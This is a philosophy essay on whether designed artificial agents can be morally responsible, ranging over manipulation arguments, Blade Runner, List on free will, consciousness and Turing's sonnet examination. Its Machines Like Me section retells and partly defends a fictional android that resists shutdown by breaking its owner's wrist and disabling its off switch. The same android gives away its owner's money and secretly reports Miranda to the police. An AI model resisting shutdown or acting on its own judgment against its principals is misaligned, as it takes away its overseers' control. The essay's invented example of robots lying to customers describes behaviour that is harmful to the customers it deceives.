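Two other philosophers, Chomanski and Musiał, criticise the designers' conduct. Chomanski imagines artificial people programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. Even after reflecting on its desires, such a servant would find it almost impossible to want another career. He argues that the programmers are manipulative because they treat the servant's choice of life as theirs to make. Musiał thinks that any intentional design of an artificial person is manipulative. Even if both are right about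 the designers, their guilt does not clear the servant, just as Victor's guilt did not clear his creature. A servant that cheats a shopkeeper to please its employer may fully understand that cheating is wrong.

### Instant adults and implanted memories

These disputes depend on whether an agent's past matters to responsibility in its own right, as Fischer and Ravizza's history condition implies. Harry Frankfurt denied that it does. On his view, an agent acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict who is glad of his craving therefore acts on it freely, unlike one who hates it, regardless of how either came to have it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, Frankfurt wrote, and "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". He saw no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent.

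Frankfurt's view easily explains how a designed agent could be responsible. But it also has the unwelcome implication that Beth acts freely, because she is glad of her new desires, and can deserve blame or praise for acting on them. McKenna calls this a "jarring claim". A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Beth's new values really are hers now, whatever the dean did. If she neglects her dying mother to finish an article, she does so with full understanding and no regret. The reply has some force, but it is weakened by the fact that the scientists also removed whatever in Beth would have objected.

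A history condition can be negative or positive. Mele's is negative and rules out a past in which someone bypassed the agent's capacity to control her own mental life. Fischer and Ravizza's is positive and requires the agent to have come to own the process that produces her acts. She must have come to see herself as a fair target of other people's judgment, which Robert Harris perhaps never did. They add that this view of herself must rest on her evidence in an appropriate way. Without that requirement, an agent could meet the condition even if a scientist had installed the view along with everything else.

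The two forms give different results for an agent with no past. McKenna explores this with two imaginary women. Suzie Normal is an ordinary adult with an ordinary history. A god instantly creates Suzie Instant as a psychological copy of Suzie Normal, with apparent memories of a life she never lived. Suppose that a minute later each woman tells the same cruel lie for the same spiteful reason. Mele's condition gives no ground for excusing Suzie Instant, because she had no earlier values for anyone to bypass. Fischer and Ravizza's condition seems at first to excuse her, because her view of herself rests on memories of things that did not happen.

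It is hard to excuse her. She knows what the lie will do and wants to do it, and if her victim demands her reasons, she can give them as well as Suzie Normal can. So she is answerable, in the sense set out earlier, from her first minute. It is less clear that the spite expresses her own character, since the god copied it from somebody else a minute ago. Perhaps an agent's history matters more to whether an act is attributable to her than to whether she must justify it.

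The synthetic humans in Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), called replicants, are in a similar position. The Tyrell Corporation makes them as adults and sends them to work in space colonies. Rachael, an experimental model, thinks she is human because she remembers a childhood, including a spider that built a web outside her window. Then Deckard, who hunts escaped replicants for the police, recites her memories to her, which belong to the niece of the company's head, Eldon Tyrell. Tyrell explains that giving replicants a past cushions their emotions and makes the replicants easier to control.

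Rachael later shoots Leon, a replicant who is about to kill Deckard. By then she knows that the childhood she remembers was someone else's, so her picture of herself no longer depends on it. She trembles afterwards, as a person might after killing someone. If the false memories ever excused her actions, they probably no longer do by the time she fires.

Roy Batty, the leader of the escaped replicants, comes closer to meeting Fischer and Ravizza's condition. He is less than four years old, and the film never suggests that he has false memories of a childhood, but before killing Tyrell he tells him that he has done "questionable things". Evidently he has learned from experience that others may judge him. The designers expected his model to develop its own emotions after a few years, so they limited its lifespan to four. This meant that he would die at about the age when he might begin to take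 responsibility for his actions.

So a positive history condition does not rule out responsibility for designed agents, though it may delay it. A robot might satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition if it spent some years among people who criticised it and came to understand their criticism as directed at its own choices. Whether any robot could come to see itself that way is a separate question, but having a designer would not prevent it.

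### Looking for a difference

Compatibilists can reply to Mele either by accepting that Ernie is responsible or by finding a difference between him and ordinary people. Frankfurt and Gary Watson accept that he is responsible because they think history never matters, while Fischer accepts it because he thinks Ernie's history is good enough. Watson adds that a suspicious history may seem to rule out responsibility only because the story leaves out what the resulting person is like. Once the details are filled in, Ernie is a reflective adult who considered the charity's needs and robbed it anyway.

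Anyone who thinks Ernie is innocent must find the difference between him and an ordinary person. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed one in 2017. Among an act's many causes, they look for its causal source, the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable link to the act. The act must tend to happen when that factor is present and not when it is absent, even as circumstances vary. For example, a woman who decides to go home would have stayed if she had decided to stay, and would still have gone if it had been raining. A flat tyre might have stopped her, but no other factor is linked so reliably to her going home, so her decision is the source. It would not be the source if a kidnapper had been waiting to take her home whatever she decided.

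Ernie's decision is also closely linked to the theft, but Diana's plan has a more stable link because she would have allowed for any change in the circumstances. Had the charity used a different bank, she would have arranged the atoms differently and still got her theft. Gudmunsen compares this to designing a golf ball for the moon, where the designer would choose a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity. No one makes such corrections for an ordinary thief, whose genes and upbringing helped to make him dishonest but might have produced an honest man in slightly different circumstances. This difference gives Deery and Nahmias a reason to reject Mele's second premise without rejecting determinism.

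An invented example, with invented figures, shows how the test might apply to machines. Two robots sell coats, and each tells a customer that a coat fits when it is plainly too small. Each lie might come from the company's decision, before the robot left the factory, to put sales ahead of honesty, or from the robot's own assessment, just before it spoke, of whether the customer should buy. A tester could take 100 situations in which a customer tries on a coat that is too small, reverse one of these possible causes in each, leave the background unchanged, and see whether the robot's answer changes.

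The first robot's script makes it praise the fit of any coat that has been in the shop for more than a month. It uses its own assessment only for newer coats. In 94 of the 100 situations the coat is old, so a different decision by the company would have changed the robot's answer. In the other 6 the coat is new, and the answer depends on the robot's assessment.

The second robot began with a general goal of selling coats and learned how to treat customers during two years in the shop. Half of its 100 situations involve kinds of customer the company tested it on, and the other half involve kinds it met only at work.

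| Cause reversed (invented figures) | Scripted robot: answers changed, of 100 | Trained robot: tested kinds of customer, of 50 | Trained robot: new kinds of customer, of 50 | Trained robot: total, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's decision | 94 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| The robot's own assessment | 6 | 40 | 48 | 88 |

By these figures, the company is the source of the scripted robot's lie, by 94 to 6, and the trained robot is the source of its own, by 88 to 50. The second result reverses if only the tested kinds of customer count, with the company leading by 45 to 40. The company could also take back control by supervising the robot. If it retrained the robot whenever the robot lost a sale by being honest, reversing the company's decision might change 45 of the 50 answers to new kinds of customer. The company's total would then rise from 50 to 90, just ahead of the robot's 88.

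The invented example exposes a weakness because it doesn't settle which situations should count. It also shows that two machines with equally firm designers can have different histories in the relevant sense. Even if the trained robot came out ahead in the comparison, that would remove only one excuse. It would not make the robot guilty, since the robot might still have no idea why lying is wrong.

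Hannah Tierney and David Glick raise other technical difficulties and also object that an agent is not always excused when the source of his action lies outside him. Suppose a driver who is not paying attention hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have the more stable link to the crash, but the driver is surely still responsible. The natural repair is to say that only other agents can take responsibility away, as Robyn Repko Waller's condition does. On her view, a person deserves less blame for an act if another agent effectively intended her to do it and brought it about by intervening, unless she deliberately got that agent to form the intention.

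Gudmunsen keeps the restriction to agents but drops the requirement of intention, proposing that an agent cannot be responsible for an act if another agent's action is its causal source. Suppose Diana foresees that implanting the zygote will also change Mary and so cause her to do something twenty years later, but does not care whether Mary does it. Mary still seems to be a victim of manipulation, even though Diana did not intend the act.

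This matters a good deal for machines, because they often do harm that nobody planned. Nobody intended Matthias's robot dog to gallop through the apartment. Under Waller's condition, the dog's design therefore does not excuse it, although something else may well do so. Under Gudmunsen's condition, the design may excuse it if the engineers' choices had the most stable link with the galloping.

Fischer thinks it is a mistake to focus on agents at all. If Diana put the zygote together by accident, he finds it unclear why her being an agent should make any difference to Ernie. Mele has a similar case in which Beth gets Ann's values by passing through an electrical field. Mele thinks Beth has lost her autonomy just as surely as if the dean had caused the change. Gudmunsen accepts that his own condition implies she has not lost it, and says this does not seem counterintuitive to him.

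His view is hard to accept. Beth loses the same values in both versions and has no more say in one than in the other. The main difference is that one version has a dean to blame, which may be why people excuse her more readily there. But blaming the dean does not reduce the blame Beth may deserve, because blame has no fixed total. Either the electrical field excuses her too, or the dean's interference excuses her only because of what it did to her.

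Gudmunsen must also explain why ordinary people pass his test, since parents, teachers and friends influence nearly everything they do. He replies that these influences are usually the source of only some of a person's acts. An exception might be someone whose parents or cult indoctrinated her from birth. Evolution also gives humans drives, such as hunger and the urge to protect babies, that a would-be manipulator has to overcome. Parents who conceive a child only pass on genes mixed by chance and biology. An engineer's choices meet no such resistance in a machine, so Gudmunsen concludes that every existing designed system fails the test, including those that engineers produce by ordinary machine learning. He thinks artificial agents could probably pass only if they evolved.

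The claim about machine learning is too hasty. It concerns which of several causes has the most stable link to what a machine does, and that will vary between machines and between acts, as it did with the coats. Gudmunsen supports the claim by reasoning about design in general and does not measure any actual system. A machine that learns from people its designers never met has sources of behaviour besides its designers, even if none is as old as a drive like hunger.

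In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. The theories differ in how severely they constrain the designer, and the replies to Mele make the reasons fairly clear. If Frankfurt is right, the designer need only build an agent with the right structure of desires. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, the agent also needs time among others to come to own its dispositions. If an outside agent's influence excuses the designed agent, the designer must give up a good deal of control over what it will do. Few companies would want to do this, because that control makes the product safe to sell.

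This is a better conclusion than Hakli and Mäkelä's. Having a designer seems to affect an agent's responsibility only if the designer also does something else, such as damaging the agent's understanding, bypassing values it already had, or controlling its later choices in a way that nothing else can weaken. Some designers do none of these things. The conclusion would not satisfy Pereboom, who would excuse robots along with everyone else.

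### List on free will in AI systems

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) asks what a system must be able to do now to have free will, regardless of who made it. He rejects any definition of free will that requires control over everything that shaped one's personality, because no human being has that. A judge deciding whether a defendant signed a contract freely asks whether he was competent or, for instance, sleepwalking, not whether he made his own character.

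List sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. Its beliefs and desires must also control its acts, meaning that they make the difference to what it does. For example, a man who raises his arm to vote controls the movement because he would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances.

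List judges whether a system meets these conditions by looking at how best to explain its behavior. He excludes a thermostat because its behavior is easy to explain without mentioning choice, and a simple chess computer because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well. An AI system might be too complex to explain this way in practice, so that people could understand it only as an agent that weighs options. That would be good evidence that it is such an agent. List does not claim to settle whether any current system qualifies.

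The condition about alternatives looks hard to meet for a computer that runs on deterministic instructions. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, but a description of the system's beliefs and goals omits most of that detail and may be compatible with several different acts. He thinks this higher level is the one that matters for choice, in people as well as machines. Critics may reply that an act is not really possible if the full state of the circuits rules it out. But the same objection would apply to human neurons, and List is defending only a conception of free will that could apply to both people and machines.

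List also argues that predictable choices can be free. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, and he makes that choice freely even though his friends can predict it. On this view, Ernie's theft can be free even though Diana's foreknowledge makes it seem inevitable, because she foresaw that he would deliberate and decide to steal. Ernie therefore appears to meet List's three conditions for free will.

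Courtenage objects that List's approach cannot detect covert manipulation because it relies on what observers can see of a system's behavior. He is right about Beth, since an observer would explain both Ann's behavior and the new Beth's by their love of work, and would see no trace of the scientists. List's conditions use much the same idea of a difference-making cause as Deery and Nahmias's test, but List stops once he finds such a cause inside the agent, while Deery and Nahmias also ask whether an earlier cause has an even more stable link to the action.

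List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which makes the objection less serious. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but people do not blame them, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that moral agency also requires. Someone who believes in a history condition could accept everything List says about free will and add that condition for responsibility. List himself adds only the capacity for moral thought, and Ernie has as much of that as anyone. A robot that met List's three conditions for free will but not his standard for responsibility would, like the ape, lack enough capacity for moral thought, and a better design might provide it.

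## Adam in "Machines Like Me" and whether a responsible agent must be conscious

Many people would refuse to blame a robot they thought felt nothing, even if it had a loose design, a long history and a good grasp of moral argument. Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) is about such a robot, which may feel nothing or may feel a great deal. The novel is set in an alternative London of 1982, where Britain has lost the Falklands War and the mathematician Alan Turing, who in reality died in 1954, is seventy and has made intelligent machines possible. A company puts twenty-five synthetic humans on sale, thirteen called Eve and twelve called Adam. Charlie Friend, an unsuccessful currency trader, spends £86,000 of inherited money on an Adam.

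The buyer can set Adam's personality on scales such as agreeableness and extraversion. Charlie sets half of them and asks Miranda, the neighbour he is in love with, to set the rest, so that Adam will be a little like their child. Turing later tells Charlie that the settings had no real effect, so Adam can hardly blame his owners for his character.

Adam soon warns Charlie that Miranda may be a liar. He also sleeps with her once and says he loves her. When Charlie jealously tries to turn Adam off at the switch on the back of his neck, Adam breaks Charlie's wrist, and he later disables the switch. He promises not to sleep with Miranda again and writes her some 2,000 haiku instead. He also takes over Charlie's trading and does far better than Charlie did.

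Miranda has in fact lied in court. Her friend Mariam killed herself after Peter Gorringe raped her. Miranda punished him by having sex with him and then accusing him of rape, and her testimony sent him to prison. She and Charlie now hope to adopt Mark, a small boy whose parents abused him, and a criminal charge could ruin their chances. Adam gives his trading profits to charity and hands the police a file on Miranda's perjury. Charlie hits him on the head with a hammer. As he shuts down, Adam recites a last haiku about machines that will outlast people, and says it expresses only regret. Miranda still gets six months in prison. When Charlie delivers the body to Turing, Turing says he hopes such an attack will one day be a serious crime.

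### Doing wrong and being wronged

The novel raises two questions that readers can easily confuse. One is whether Adam did wrong when he broke Charlie's wrist, gave away the money and reported Miranda. The other is whether Charlie wronged Adam. Adam can have done wrong only if he is a moral agent, and he can have been wronged only if he is a moral patient.

Most readers will probably answer both questions by deciding whether Adam feels anything. If he does, Charlie's reaching for the switch is like drugging a lodger for sleeping with his girlfriend, and breaking Charlie's wrist is an excessive but understandable response. If he feels nothing, a product has injured its owner, and Charlie's complaint is with the manufacturer. The money is a stranger case. If Adam is only Charlie's property, the profits belong to Charlie, but Adam can't have stolen them, because property cannot steal. If Adam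 is a person, he can steal, but he also has a good claim to some of the money, because he earned it working for an owner without wages.

McEwan wanted readers to be unsure whether Adam is "a cold-blooded machine or a sentient being", a question he asks in an interview quoted by Colella (2023) in *The Science of Fiction*. On the first day, Charlie, the narrator, notices that if Adam behaved as if he were in pain, Charlie would feel obliged to believe him, even though he does not think Adam can feel anything. Colella observes that Charlie tends to change the subject just when Adam seems most human. After Adam giggles like a child in church, Charlie turns to the history of germs. When he overhears Adam in bed with Miranda, he hates him as he would hate another man, and then describes the failure of self-driving cars.

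The evidence for Adam's feelings is also second-hand. *Turing's Missing Algorithm* (Kopka and Schaffeld 2020) points out that readers never get Adam's own thoughts and have to rely on Charlie, his jealous rival. Turing assures Charlie that Adam was sentient and had a self, and that it makes no difference whether neurons or microprocessors produced it. But Colella argues that Turing persuades Charlie more with theories than with anything Adam did. Better evidence may be that several of the other androids destroyed themselves, apparently in despair at the cruelty and waste around them. A machine with no inner life might do this too, but it would be hard to explain why anyone had built it that way.

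Whether Charlie wronged Adam seems to depend on whether Adam could feel. Torrance (2014) defends a realist view on which a being's claim to moral concern is closely tied to its ability to experience conscious satisfaction or suffering. Whether a being has this ability doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. On the rival view, which he calls social-relational, moral status depends on how a society treats the being. Adam would then have very little moral status, since nobody punishes Charlie. Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Rewriting the Human*, compare Adam to the *homo sacer*, a figure the philosopher Giorgio Agamben discusses, whom anyone could kill without committing a crime.

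The realist view is more plausible because it allows a whole society to be mistaken. Slaves, for example, had claims before Parliament recognised them. Charlie partly sees this. *A Plunge into Otherness* (Ferrari, 2022) describes him sitting outside a church in Clapham associated with William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, and imagining Wilberforce taking up the cause of the Adams and Eves.

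Charlie would still be at fault even if Adam turned out to feel nothing. A hunter who fires into a moving bush without looking does wrong even if only the wind was moving it. Charlie had shared a home with Adam, talked with him about literature and envied him, and he swung the hammer without knowing whether he was killing someone. Turing also makes a charge that does not depend on Adam's feelings, telling Charlie that the blow negated "an important argument for the rule of law", since Adam was trying to bring a crime before a court.

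### Shame, pride and the point of blame

Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* describes an "Organic view" that would settle both questions at once. On this view, humanoid machines based on current computing technology are unlikely to be sentient, and so can be neither full moral agents nor beings that deserve moral concern for their own sake. The conclusion about moral concern follows fairly easily from the realist view of such concern. The conclusion about moral agency needs an argument, because it is not obvious why a being must be able to suffer in order to do wrong.

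The philosopher Kenneth Himma (2009) argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that a moral agent must be conscious. He defines an agent as a being that performs acts. A dog is an agent, but a tree is not, because it does not grow leaves on purpose. But only people can deliberate about reasons. His argument about consciousness runs roughly as follows.

1. A moral agent is a being that others can properly hold accountable for its behaviour.
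2. To hold a being accountable is to respond to its behaviour with praise, reward, censure or punishment.
3. These responses are rational only toward beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
4. Therefore only conscious beings can be moral agents.

Himma treats consciousness as necessary but not sufficient, so the dog is no counterexample. His third premise is most convincing when applied to punishment and reward. Locking up a machine that does not mind being locked up may keep other people safe, but it does little to punish the machine. The premise is harder to judge when applied to censure. As Talbert noted, people censure the dead, so blame can be reasonable even when its target will never feel it. People also censure companies, which feel no shame. Himma could answer that the dead were once capable of shame and that companies' directors feel it. It is hard to find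 an ordinary example of blame in which consciousness is missing altogether.

The second premise is weaker because it leaves out a common response to wrongdoing, asking the wrongdoer why he did it. It is reasonable to ask Adam why he went to the police if he acted for reasons and can give them, whether or not the question makes him ashamed. So Himma's argument may show that an unfeeling machine cannot be accountable, but not that it cannot be answerable. Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and on that view an answerable machine would be a moral agent.

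### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had already proposed in 2004 that philosophers could leave feelings out of the matter. Under their approach, which they called "mindless morality", philosophers look for three observable behaviours in a machine and don't need to ask whether it has a mental life or free will.

A system is an agent if it has interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Interactivity means that it changes its state in response to a stimulus, and autonomy means that it can also change its state without one. Adaptability means that it can change the rules that govern these changes, usually by learning. An agent is a moral agent if its acts can do moral good or harm.

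Floridi and Sanders add that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Charlie sees Adam answer questions, start conversations and change his habits after reading Shakespeare, so at Charlie's level Adam meets all three criteria. An engineer who could see every line of the learning program might find that its basic rules never change. At her level Adam would not be adaptable, and so would not be an agent. Neither observer is mistaken. List also relies on levels of description, but Floridi and Sanders do not require anything like beliefs and desires.

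They also distinguish "accountable" from "responsible", which most people use interchangeably. On their view, a machine can be accountable for a harm because it is the source of it, but it would need a mind to be responsible for it. This sense of "accountable" is much weaker than the one that involves resentment and sanctions. Floridi repeats the claim in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, where he argues that something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility.

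Mindless morality has a practical use. When Matthias's robot dog injures a child and nobody is at fault, people can still identify the dog as the source of the injury and repair or remove it. But nobody in the novel doubts that Adam broke Charlie's wrist. The characters disagree about whether he is to blame, and mindless morality is designed to leave that question open.

The criteria are also too broad. A two-year-old interacts, starts things on her own, learns quickly and can do harm, but she is the standard example of someone who is not yet a moral agent. A lift that learns might also meet them. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises both the three criteria and the attempt to define moral agents through levels of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders could reply that they are giving "moral agent" a wider meaning, which they are free to do, but then they have not refuted Himma, who was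 using the term in its old sense.

Behdadi and Munthe conclude that the debate between the standard and functional definitions of moral agency is confused and unproductive in practice. They would rather ask how far people should include machines in practices where they normally assume that participants are responsible. That question is useful, but answering it presumably requires saying what the machines are like. For example, if it is unfair to resent something that cannot understand a complaint against it, then it matters whether Adam can understand one.

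### An agent with everything except feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, keeps the ordinary, demanding standard for moral agency and argues that a being that feels nothing could meet it. She imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The philosophers can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, the inner feel of an experience, such as the way pain hurts. The robot may have access consciousness, which only means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. It might scream and pull its hand away from a hot stove without feeling any pain.

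Semler then goes through four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have each of them.

The first is the capacity to act for reasons, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman may believe for years that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it, and still use the belief when she packs her passport. Wanting something often involves a feeling, but a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without longing for one. A popular theory defines desires by how they combine with beliefs to produce action, and a robot could have desires in that sense.

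A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Pain is the obvious problem for the robot, which will never know what pain is like. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when somebody else is hurt. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

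The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind woman who has a device that gives her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but she cannot grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. Semler answers that it is implausible that the woman lacks the concept of red altogether. She can learn that blue calms people, and even why it does.

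The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three parts. Suppose a man's only quick way home is a path on which he would injure a bystander. He has to notice that he would injure someone, treat that as a reason against taking the path, and be able to change his route because of it. None of this seems to require feeling. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler replies that this confuses how people usually decide with how any agent must decide. People sometimes reason their way to a decision while feeling nothing, or while feeling inclined to do the opposite, and nobody says they failed to respond to reasons. Feelings such as fear and frustration also make people behave worse.

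The last and hardest capacity is moral understanding. Elisa Aaltola argues from the case of psychopaths, who can often work out what other people feel but do not share the feeling. If that is why they are not moral agents, the robot is not one either. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or may fall short because they have wider problems governing themselves rationally. Paulina Sliwa objects that people can know an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and that their emotions often help them see it. But Sliwa allows that there are several ways to reach moral understanding, so the robot could use a different one.

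Véliz's more persistent objection is that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that moral understanding depends less on people's own feelings than this suggests. A woman who has sometimes been sad cannot infer from that what depression is like, and people know that it is wrong to torment an octopus although they cannot imagine being one. However, Semler admits that everyone in these examples has felt something. She calls this part of her case speculative because no being yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness.

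Véliz is probably right that the robot's understanding would be incomplete. A full explanation of why cruelty is wrong has to mention that pain feels terrible, and the robot would have to take that on trust. But the robot may not need a complete understanding to be blamed. Suppose a man who has never had a migraine knows from his neighbour's doctor that his drumming gives her migraines, and he drums anyway. The complaint against him is that he knew he had a strong reason to stop and ignored it, whether or not he has ever had a headache himself. If the robot had the same knowledge and ignored it for the same reason, it is hard to see why it should be blamed less.

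Semler also argues that the robot could care enough about morality to act on it. It could want other people to be well off, and might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. Another objection is that her idea of moral agency is too weak, since perhaps only conscious acts count. She answers that this would also rule out many things that people do without thinking about them. For example, a driver who ran a red light while daydreaming could claim not to be responsible for it.

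She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who thinks moral agents must be conscious has to name a capacity that moral agency requires and that only a conscious being can have. She accepts that this will not persuade philosophers who base responsibility on emotion, such as Strawson and Shoemaker. Strawson's theory may be less of an obstacle than this suggests, though, because people can show indifference without feeling indifferent. A husband who has forgotten his wife's birthday for ten years may feel very fond of her, but she resents how little weight he gives her in what he does, and a machine could also give her too little weight.

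Remorse is a better candidate for something the robot would lack. Semler says the robot could admit it had done wrong, explain why, and offer to compensate the victim. Many victims would also want it to feel bad. If that wish is reasonable, Himma would be right that an unfeeling agent will always lack something people ordinarily want from a wrongdoer, even though it can answer for a wrong and repair it.

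If consciousness is necessary for being a moral patient but not for being a moral agent, there could be moral agents that nobody can wrong. Semler accepts this odd consequence of her view as a possibility. An unfeeling Adam could wrong Miranda but could not be wronged by her, which is the reverse of an infant's position. His owners would benefit, because they could demand decent behaviour from him without owing him any. That is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is too sure that a machine feels nothing.

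### Rules and moral understanding

Most critics think that Adam goes wrong because he applies rules he does not understand, which has little to do with consciousness. Semler allows for this kind of failure. Someone who followed a moral rulebook might recognise moral reasons, weigh them properly and act on them without understanding why those reasons matter.

Kopka and Schaffeld read Adam as a literal version of Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant argued in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asked where your friend was hiding. Adam says that "truth is everything" and that principles matter more than anyone's needs at the time. Kopka and Schaffeld say he cannot understand how Miranda could do the wrong thing for the right reasons. Ferrari similarly thinks he is too rigid to weigh her motives properly. Colella compares him to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. On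 her reading, Adam pursues one fixed goal that his makers failed to match to what people want.

The novel's Turing gives the same explanation. He says a machine needs some rules to live by, and a ban on lying is an obvious one, but social life is full of harmless and even helpful untruths. He asks who will write the algorithm for the white lie that spares a friend embarrassment, or for the lie that sends a rapist to prison.

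But Adam does not behave much like a machine following fixed rules. Kopka and Schaffeld suggest that his makers combined Kant with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Ferrari points out that Adam breaks these laws when he injures Charlie, and again when he reports Miranda. Perhaps he was following a higher rule, but if he can set aside a rule whenever something more important is at stake, he is at least weighing some considerations against others.

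Adam can also give reasons for his moral judgments. Semler borrows a test of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. Adam tells Miranda that the desire for revenge is "a crude impulse" and that it can lead to private misery, bloodshed and social breakdown. This is a fairly good reason, though not an especially Kantian one, because it condemns revenge for its results.

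Adam's failure to excuse Miranda is the main evidence that he doesn't understand her, but it is weak evidence, because understanding why someone committed a crime doesn't require excusing her. A judge might understand why a grieving woman lied under oath, feel sorry for her, and still send her to prison.

There is a good case that Adam was right to report Miranda. Gorringe had raped Mariam, but he went to prison for a rape that did not happen. Miranda chose the charge, invented the evidence and had nobody to check her judgment. Even a guilty man is entitled to a trial for what he did, partly because people who are certain of someone's guilt are sometimes wrong. Her lie could also have harmed women who tell the truth about rape, since false accusations that come to light make it easier for juries to doubt them.

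One can accept this without agreeing with Kant. The murderer at the door is a hard case for him because a lie would save the friend's life, but Mariam was already dead when Miranda lied, so her lie could only punish. Turing's comparison with white lies is misleading because white lies do not put anyone in prison. McEwan seems to have thought the dilemma more evenly balanced. Ferrari quotes him as saying that readers would sense that Adam was right about the general precept, and that Charlie and Miranda were right about the way emotion affects moral decisions. But while emotion's effect on decisions helps to explain why Charlie wants to protect Miranda, it does not make her testimony true.

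Adam's conduct is harder to defend in two other respects. Although he thinks that truth is everything, he assembles the file without telling Charlie or Miranda. This gives Miranda no chance to go to the police herself, which would have been better for her and might have counted in her favour. He also gives too little weight to Mark, who has done nothing wrong and badly needs a home. Adam might have looked for a way to correct Gorringe's conviction without putting the adoption at risk, or at least waited until Mark was safe.

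Whether this was a failure of understanding depends on whether Adam could take Mark's needs into account. If nothing about a child could have changed his decision, he could not recognize one kind of moral reason, and it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring it. Turing comes close to saying this when he claims that the androids could not understand people because people did not understand themselves. But human beings also put principles before children. A man who reports his brother for fraud, knowing that his nephews will lose their house, may be too harsh, but people would still consider him a moral agent. Adam has read a great deal of literature about people in such situations and can discuss it intelligently, so he more likely saw what would happen to Mark and judged that it mattered less.

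A lack of feeling would not explain his rigidity either. If Turing is right about him, Adam loved Miranda and reported her anyway. Miranda undoubtedly had feelings, and they led her to commit perjury. Xu and Zhou note that near the end of the novel, Charlie stands beside Adam's body and supposes that it was right to forgive him, "despite the harm he had done to Mark". Forgiving someone makes sense only if they could have done wrong, and the harm to Mark is the part of Adam's conduct that most needs forgiving.

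## Machine poets in Turing and Lem, and whether a machine can deserve credit

If Adam felt nothing, his haiku for Miranda expressed no love, and many readers would think less of them for it. The British brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) went further in *The mind of mechanical man* and made feeling a condition of having a mind at all. He gave this lecture a year after engineers at Manchester first ran a stored-program computer. He said nobody could agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". It would also have to "know that it had written it".

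Jefferson also said that no mechanism could feel certain things, including pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fused, and warmth when flattered. A machine might signal these feelings, but he called that an easy contrivance. His list is relevant to praise as well as thought, because there seems to be little point in complimenting something that cannot enjoy it.

### Turing's oral examination

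Alan Turing, who was working on the Manchester computer, told *The Times* that week that he did not think anyone could draw the line at sonnets. He added that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person would. He replied seriously a year later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed what people now call the Turing test. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

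Turing first objected that Jefferson's standard was too high. Taken strictly, it means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same would be true of other people, but we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks.

He then suggested giving the machine an oral examination, which universities use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion. In Turing's invented example, the machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick probably wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine says the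 examiner can't be serious, because people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one.

A machine could produce a good sonnet without understanding it by copying one, following a formula, or getting lucky after a million attempts. The examiner asks it to consider lines it did not write and say what is wrong with them. One answer depends on metre, another on what people associate with winter, and a third on how they use a phrase in conversation. Nobody could have stored a reply to every question of this kind in advance, so good answers are evidence that the machine can give reasons for its choice of words. The examination therefore tests something close to answerability. It does not test for feeling, and Turing said he was not denying that there was a mystery about consciousness. He only doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep giving such answers an easy contrivance.

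The line about the summer's day in the example is Shakespeare's, presumably as a joke. The machine defends the line very well, but it can't deserve credit for having thought of it. A good student could likewise defend a sonnet that her sister wrote, and the examiner would learn that she understood it but not who wrote it.

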